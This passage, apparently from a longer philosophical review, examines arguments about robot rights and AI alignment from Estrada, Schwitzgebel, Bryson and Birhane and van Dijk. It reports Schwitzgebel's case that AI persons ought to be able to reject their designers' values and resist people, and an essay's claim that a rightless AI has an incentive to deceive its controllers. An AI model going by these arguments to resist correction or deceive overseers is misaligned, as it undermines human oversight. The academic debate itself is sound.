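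This makes fair play a more modest idea that is compatible with safety. It requires evaluators to justify any difference between their standards for people and for machines, but it does not specify how strict those standards should be or how to build a system that meets them.

Estrada made a bolder claim in the paper's abstract, that extending rights to service robots "encourages an alignment of interests between humans and machines". He did not explain how, but *Consider granting AIs freedom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a possible mechanism. An AI with its own goals and no rights has an incentive to deceive the people who control it. Legal rights would reduce that incentive and let both sides gain from trade. The argument is plausible for an AI that needs human cooperation, but weaker for one that could take what it wants. It also fits poorly with Estrada's own example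 of delivery robots. He doubted that they could suffer, and if a machine has no interests, the only ones to align with ours may be those of the company that runs it.

### Schwitzgebel on safe and aligned persons

Eric Schwitzgebel, who had discussed Estrada's social-role argument in 2017, later made a different case against alignment. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, calls an AI safe if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and aligned if its goals match human goals. A person, in his sense, is any being with moral standing similar to a human's. His argument runs as follows:

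1. An AI that is safe and aligned is unable to turn down the values its designers gave it and to resist people who oppress it.
2. An AI whose moral standing is like a human's ought to be able to do both.
3. Therefore nobody should make an AI with that standing safe and aligned.

His main example is Klara, the devoted artificial companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Klara would gladly die to make her assigned child's life modestly better, and she ends up in a junkyard, content with her years of service. Schwitzgebel thinks making her would be an atrocity, even though she is happy, because her makers left her unable to value herself as an equal. He holds that self-respect, the recognition of one's own moral worth, is good in itself. He argues that if we ought to recognise the worth of every other person, it would be odd to make an exception of ourselves. He admits that classical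 utilitarians will probably disagree, since a world full of delighted servants contains much pleasure.

He does not object to an AI person choosing humble work. He describes a custodian at his university who has cleaned the student cafeteria since the 1980s, enjoys the job and spends his weekends riding a motorcycle through the desert. A robot that chose such a life for similar reasons would not lack self-respect. It would also be neither safe nor aligned, because it would leave if conditions worsened and would not give up its motorcycle just because a human wanted it.

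The first premise depends on these strong definitions. If alignment means conforming to human *values*, a self-respecting robot might count as aligned, since most people value self-respect and admire those who resist oppression. The argument works better against systems that conform to whatever their owners *intend*. Schwitzgebel acknowledges that he needs definitions that are at least "moderately strong".

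Schwitzgebel's conclusion has a different basis from Estrada's, though the two may sound alike. Schwitzgebel considers only persons, whose standing might come from consciousness, rationality or other features, and his argument does not apply to a delivery robot that feels nothing. *Why care about AI personhood?* similarly argues that thinking in terms of control and alignment may be incomplete or untenable *if* AI systems are persons. Estrada's fair play applies to machines that are not persons, and he offered it as a way of achieving alignment, whereas Schwitzgebel thinks aligning a person would be wrong, however it was done.

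Klara shows how far apart these views can be. Estrada's test would compare her with a human companion, and her owners would be unfair if they *demanded* more sacrifice from her than from an employee. But if she met every standard for the job and then volunteered to give up her life, the test would reveal no double standard, while Schwitzgebel would still say that her makers had wronged her. Estrada comes closer to Schwitzgebel when he suggests that a robot acting for a human might eventually act legally for itself, since it would then no longer owe loyalty to anyone else.

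Schwitzgebel also says that a malevolent or unaligned superintelligence might cause human extinction. He would accept creating one safe and aligned AI person if that were the only way to save humanity. Otherwise, he recommends making safe and aligned systems only when we know that they lack humanlike moral standing. That condition is hard to meet, because he does not expect anyone to settle what gives a being such standing, or how to detect it in an AI, within the next twenty years.

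## Why does he object to putting humans first in AI ethics?

When Estrada wrote his 2020 article, governments and universities were calling their AI plans human-centred. France had a programme called "AI for Humanity", and Stanford had an Institute for Human-Centered AI. Estrada noticed that such proposals did not define "human" or explain how to decide who counts. Meanwhile, police forces, lenders and employers were using AI in ways that often hurt people who were already badly off. He doubted that a policy centred on "the human" would protect all of these people.

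### A term from animal advocacy

Estrada uses the term *human supremacy* for the view that policy should systematically privilege human interests. He took it from activists and scholars in animal rights and environmental ethics, who use it to criticise policies that neglect the welfare of animals and ecosystems. The analogy with white supremacy is deliberately provocative. Both terms refer to institutions that favour one group, as well as to individual prejudice.

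Estrada put limits on the analogy. Comparing oppressed people to livestock is insensitive, because racial slavery relied on that comparison. He also cited the animal studies scholar Anthony Nocella's point that animals need human activists to do their political work, while oppressed people have led their own resistance. Estrada therefore said that he was comparing a tactic, *classification by type*, which sorts agents into kinds and fixes their standing accordingly. He said he was not comparing the experiences of robots with those of any oppressed group, and did not hope to "liberate" robots. He also did not want everyone to stop talking about humanity, since racists have always treated some people's humanity as provisional.

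He thought the label was easier to apply in AI than in environmental policy, because AI ethicists openly put humans first. His main example was the AI researcher Joanna Bryson.

### What Bryson argues

In the mid-1990s, Bryson worked on a humanoid robot that did not function. Colleagues kept telling her, unprompted, that it would be unethical to unplug it. In 1998 she and Philip Kime published *Just Another Artifact*, which opens with a workshop where scientists and journalists imagined machines deciding that humanity was not worth supporting. In a 2011 revision, *Just an Artifact*, they trace both such fears and the sense of obligation to robots to people identifying too readily with machines. People do this because they think of language and reason as the essence of being human, and they tend to feel obliged to whatever they identify with. Bryson and Kime argue that the real dangers of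 AI, like those of factories and weapons, come from the people who control it.

The early paper got little attention, and Bryson chose a more provocative title for a later attempt, according to the *Imaginary Worlds* podcast episode *The Robot Uprising*. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) explained that by "slaves" she meant "servants you own". She argues that people are responsible for what robots do because people design them and determine their goals, directly or indirectly. Damaging a robot can be wasteful, as damaging a piano can, but she sees no reason to program the robot to mind. She says builders should give robots mass-produced bodies and backed-up memories, so that nobody would hesitate to save a person rather than a robot from a fire. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson states the principle: "We are therefore obliged not to build AI we are obliged to."

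In the 2010 chapter, Bryson worried that people have limited time and attention for relationships, and that robots might take up too much of both. A robot is easier company than a friend, since its owner can delete an embarrassing moment from its memory or turn it off and go to bed. She admitted that robots could be good for some people, as dogs are for isolated elderly people. She also worried that institutions could use robots to avoid responsibility. If an army can blame a robot for a killing, its commanders can escape blame themselves. Automation can weaken responsibility even without advanced AI. When an early Sunday train fails to stop at an unstaffed station, nobody is there to apologise or find the passengers a taxi to the airport.

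Her later work turned to the law. Estrada quotes her warning that a corporation could set up purely synthetic entities with few assets to bear its legal and tax liabilities. Legal persons have left creditors unpaid before. A group of states used the International Tin Council to try to corner the world tin market, and it went insolvent when the price collapsed. Its creditors could not recover their money from the states because their contracts were with the Council.

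In *Clones should not be slaves*, Bryson (2015) withdrew the word "slave". She had assumed everyone agreed that humans cannot be slaves, and had expected the word to emphasise that robots are not human. She now realised that nobody can use it without invoking its human history, and had stopped using the line in talks. Estrada describes the post as an apology for insensitive language, though it reads more like a correction. He objected that she had kept the view behind the word.

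### Estrada's objections to Bryson

Estrada argued that if people have obligations to whatever they identify with, and they identify with machines, then they would seem to have some obligations to machines. Bryson and Kime therefore need to explain why identifying with machines is a mistake. One of their reasons is that people overestimate what machines can do. Estrada answered that sports fans are often too optimistic about a game, but nobody concludes that they are wrong to identify with their team.

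This is true of fans, because their loyalty doesn't depend on winning. But people who objected to unplugging a robot that had never worked may have thought it would be harmed. If so, their concern did depend on a mistake. Estrada is more persuasive when he takes up Bryson and Kime's idea that ethics helps hold a society together. On that view, whether empathy for machines is good or bad for a society is an open question that only evidence could answer.

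He also accused Bryson of zero-sum reasoning, in which every obligation to a machine takes something from a person. He pointed to a passage noting that the money spent protecting the *Mona Lisa* could go to people in need, and concluded that Bryson and Kime regard fine art as a threat to social cohesion. The 2011 version doesn't support this reading. Bryson and Kime use the painting to show that we already face hard choices between people and artifacts. They treat art as worthy of respect, saying that AI may come to deserve the respect we owe "libraries, books, architecture and works of art".

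The charge fits Bryson's remarks about time better. Someone who spends an evening talking to a robot can't spend that evening with a friend. But they might otherwise have watched television, which Bryson also counts as a poor substitute for company, and in that case the robot takes no time away from a human relationship.

Estrada's third objection was to a principle in a 2017 article by Bryson and two co-authors, that the law should prefer humans when their moral rights conflict with equally weighty rights of another type of entity. They called this a "light thumb on the scale" and accepted that it was speciesism. Estrada replied that humans and machines are not two species, and that "human supremacy" was the better name. However, the principle only breaks ties, so it is much weaker than a policy of systematically privileging human interests. It would not let a trivial human interest override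 a serious claim by something else. Bryson's treatment of robots as property is more one-sided, but she thinks robots have no interests that could compete with ours, so "supremacy" does not describe her view either.

Estrada's harshest criticism of Bryson was that, for her, "the problem with slavery is that we were enslaving the wrong things". He was right that her chapter describes domestic service from the employer's side. She mentions that about 30% of households in a set of British villages had servants, and Estrada asked about the other 70%. But Bryson also wrote that human servants have goals and interests that they deserve to be able to pursue. Denying people that chance is a large part of what makes slavery wrong, and this objection would not apply to a robot that had no interests.

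Estrada also noted that a company does not need anyone's empathy to hide behind a legal person, and that Bryson cited no case of a humanlike robot serving this purpose. This is a fair criticism of how she connects her worry about empathy to her legal worry, but it does not answer the legal worry, since the Tin Council's creditors lost their money even though no one had mistaken the Council for a human being.

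### How protecting humans could lead to sorting them

Estrada's central argument does not depend on robots mattering morally. It can be set out in four steps:

1. A policy that puts humans first leaves a system of domination in place and makes robots its proper targets.
2. Humans are exempt, so institutions need ways to identify them, "if only so they are not mistaken for robots".
3. Institutions therefore end up classifying people as well as machines.
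4. Those who already hold power benefit from a stable hierarchy, so they promote it.

The first two steps are doubtful for most machines. People own and scrap washing machines without anyone having to prove that they are human. Such proof is needed only where people and machines are easy to confuse. Bryson recommended making robots that don't look human, which would reduce the confusion and so the need for checks.

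Online, however, people and bots are often confused. One response is to require bot operators to disclose their bots. California's 2018 law, for example, barred people from using an undisclosed bot to deceive others about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. Such a rule puts the burden on the operator, so ordinary users don't have to prove they're human.

Enforcement is harder because a platform has to guess which unlabelled accounts are automated, and it will sometimes mistake a person for a bot. That person then has to prove that they are human, which is what Estrada feared. He also noted that people use "bot" as an insult to discredit one another. Some cases don't fit either label. Kiwibots, a company in the San Francisco Bay Area, paid people in Colombia less than $2 an hour to control its delivery robots, so calling the machines robots is accurate but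 hides the workers who control them.

Proof-of-personhood schemes fit his argument better. They require users to prove they are human, for instance with an iris scan or an identity document, so they sort people directly. A refugee without papers might fail the check, and a dissident might be afraid to take it. Whoever runs the scheme could also gain power over who may speak. How much power depends on the design, since a system that records each user's identity reveals more than one that only confirms the user is human.

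But these schemes do not show that putting humans first causes the sorting. A country that gave bots every protection Estrada wants would still have to count people, because accounts are easy to make and one person could otherwise vote a thousand times through a thousand bots.

Classification by type can also protect people. Fasel, who opposes basing robot rights on individual traits, warned in a 2023 talk that doing so could undermine the equality of vulnerable humans. If rights depended on reasoning ability, a clever machine might outrank a person with a severe cognitive disability. He would assign any robot rights by group, or "quasi species", so that a person with dementia has human rights simply by being human. Estrada could answer that societies have often disputed who belongs to the group. He quotes Charles Mills, who wrote that "most persons are non-persons", meaning that societies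 have refused to recognise most humans as persons. Such exclusion is a reason to make membership unconditional for everyone born human, and it is hard to see how to do that without a category of humans.

### Nonideal AI ethics and the activists' bots

Estrada's alternative was *nonideal AI ethics*, which starts from existing oppression and tries to reduce it. He combined Mills's criticism of idealised theories with the work of the feminist philosopher Serene Khader. Khader argues that feminists need neither impose Western values on everyone nor give up universal claims. In her view, they can agree to oppose sexist oppression without agreeing on an ideal culture, and the best methods will vary from place to place.

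In the same way, Estrada argued, AI ethicists need not agree on what an ideal agent is like. They can keep using human rights law, which he called an important and useful tool, without treating it as defining who can matter. This is a sensible way to choose priorities, but it doesn't rule out a human-centred ethics. Someone who thinks only humans and animals matter could also begin with the people AI is hurting now.

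His first example was the bots that Mexican activists used against censorship in the #Tanhuato case. He wrote that in such a case "silencing bots is silencing people". His second was #botALLY, a community of people who made bots for art, jokes and other harmless purposes. When a change to Twitter's automation rules threatened many of these bots, the developers organised and persuaded the company to let some of them keep running.

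Both cases show that removing a bot can wrong someone. But in the first, the people wronged are the activists and their readers, and freedom of speech already explains why. The #botALLY developers didn't claim much for the bots themselves either. Kazemi, who made the headline bot, told Estrada that the name had "always been a bit tongue in cheek" and was more a label for well-meaning bot makers than a sign of friendship with robots. He also said, "I just don't want my bots doing things that I wouldn't do myself", which puts the responsibility on the maker.

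Estrada thought the developers took *more* responsibility for their bots because they identified closely with them, whereas Bryson had expected over-identification to make people take less. The example shows that close identification and responsibility can go together, at least among hobbyists who build bots by hand and hear complaints from their friends. A large company has more to gain by blaming the machine. Bryson could also accept the example, because her 2010 chapter suggested that people who disliked the servant metaphor could think of a robot as an extension of themselves. Estrada complained that this would encourage people to identify with machines. It would, but people who see a machine as part of themselves have a good reason to answer for what it does.

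In April 2023, when Twitter was removing bots on a much larger scale, he again defended robot rights in similar terms. He argued that although people could still post the bots' output by hand, the removals were destroying communities that had grown up around the bots. He presented protecting the bots as part of protecting people from injustice, which makes the bots' claim to protection depend on the people around them.

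### Would robot rights help oppressed people?

Birhane and van Dijk, among the sharpest critics of robot rights, share Estrada's concern for the oppressed. In *Robot Rights?* (2020), they agree with Bryson that human well-being should come first, but they object to calling robots slaves. They argue that nobody can dehumanise something that was never human, so anyone who calls a robot a slave has already imagined it as a kind of person. They see technology as part of how people live in the world, much as a blind person's cane extends the body. They therefore think a robot is not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights.

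Birhane and van Dijk compare mistreating a robot to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants believed they were hurting another person. The person was an actor and came to no harm, but some participants were badly shaken. Someone who treats a humanlike robot cruelly may likewise damage their own character, or society may decide that it doesn't want such behaviour to become normal. Birhane and van Dijk can therefore share part of Estrada's concern, that habits of domination affect people, without regarding the robot as a victim.

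They also object to arguments that place robots after slaves and women in a history of widening moral concern. They argue that robots are our model of what it means to use someone as a mere instrument, so adding robots to the list insults the people on it. Estrada had tried to avoid this insult by comparing tactics, not experiences. His argument about sorting people avoids it because people are the ones at risk, but it is less clear that his broader talk of robot "abjection" does.

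Birhane and van Dijk call robot rights a first-world concern that diverts attention from biased systems, exploited workers and lost privacy. This is also a zero-sum argument. Estrada's article is some evidence against it, because it discusses facial recognition and underpaid robot operators alongside the status of bots. He replied to them only briefly, citing their agreement with Bryson as a sign that human supremacy still had support.

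Their argument about accountability is harder to answer. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2021), in *Debunking Robot Rights*, argue that the best legal comparison is with corporate rights, which they say have undermined elections and the rights of workers and consumers in the United States. Limiting machines is more important than giving them rights, and any proposed right should be judged by its effects on the people who own, use and are affected by the machine. The published version, *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (2024), warns that fantasies about robots could shield today's AI industry from legal accountability. Estrada's own examples do not require that risk, because a law that protected the activists' speech and gave hobbyists a right to appeal when a platform removed their bots would achieve most of what he wanted while keeping humans accountable.

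In *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, Bryson (2026) makes a similar argument about power. She says that her early work has since been developed much better, and holds that nobody can build an artifact that is a human's peer. If given responsibility, anything that a company can manufacture and quickly copy would become "just a vector of power for capital". Estrada feared that a hierarchy with humans at the top would serve those who already have power, and Bryson fears the same of legal personhood for machines. Her argument is stronger on this point because machines are so easy to copy. If every delivery robot had its own claim to the sidewalk, the company that could afford the most robots would get the most space. To protect a hobbyist's single bot without also protecting a company's ten thousand, the law would have to distinguish robots by who runs them and for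 what purpose.
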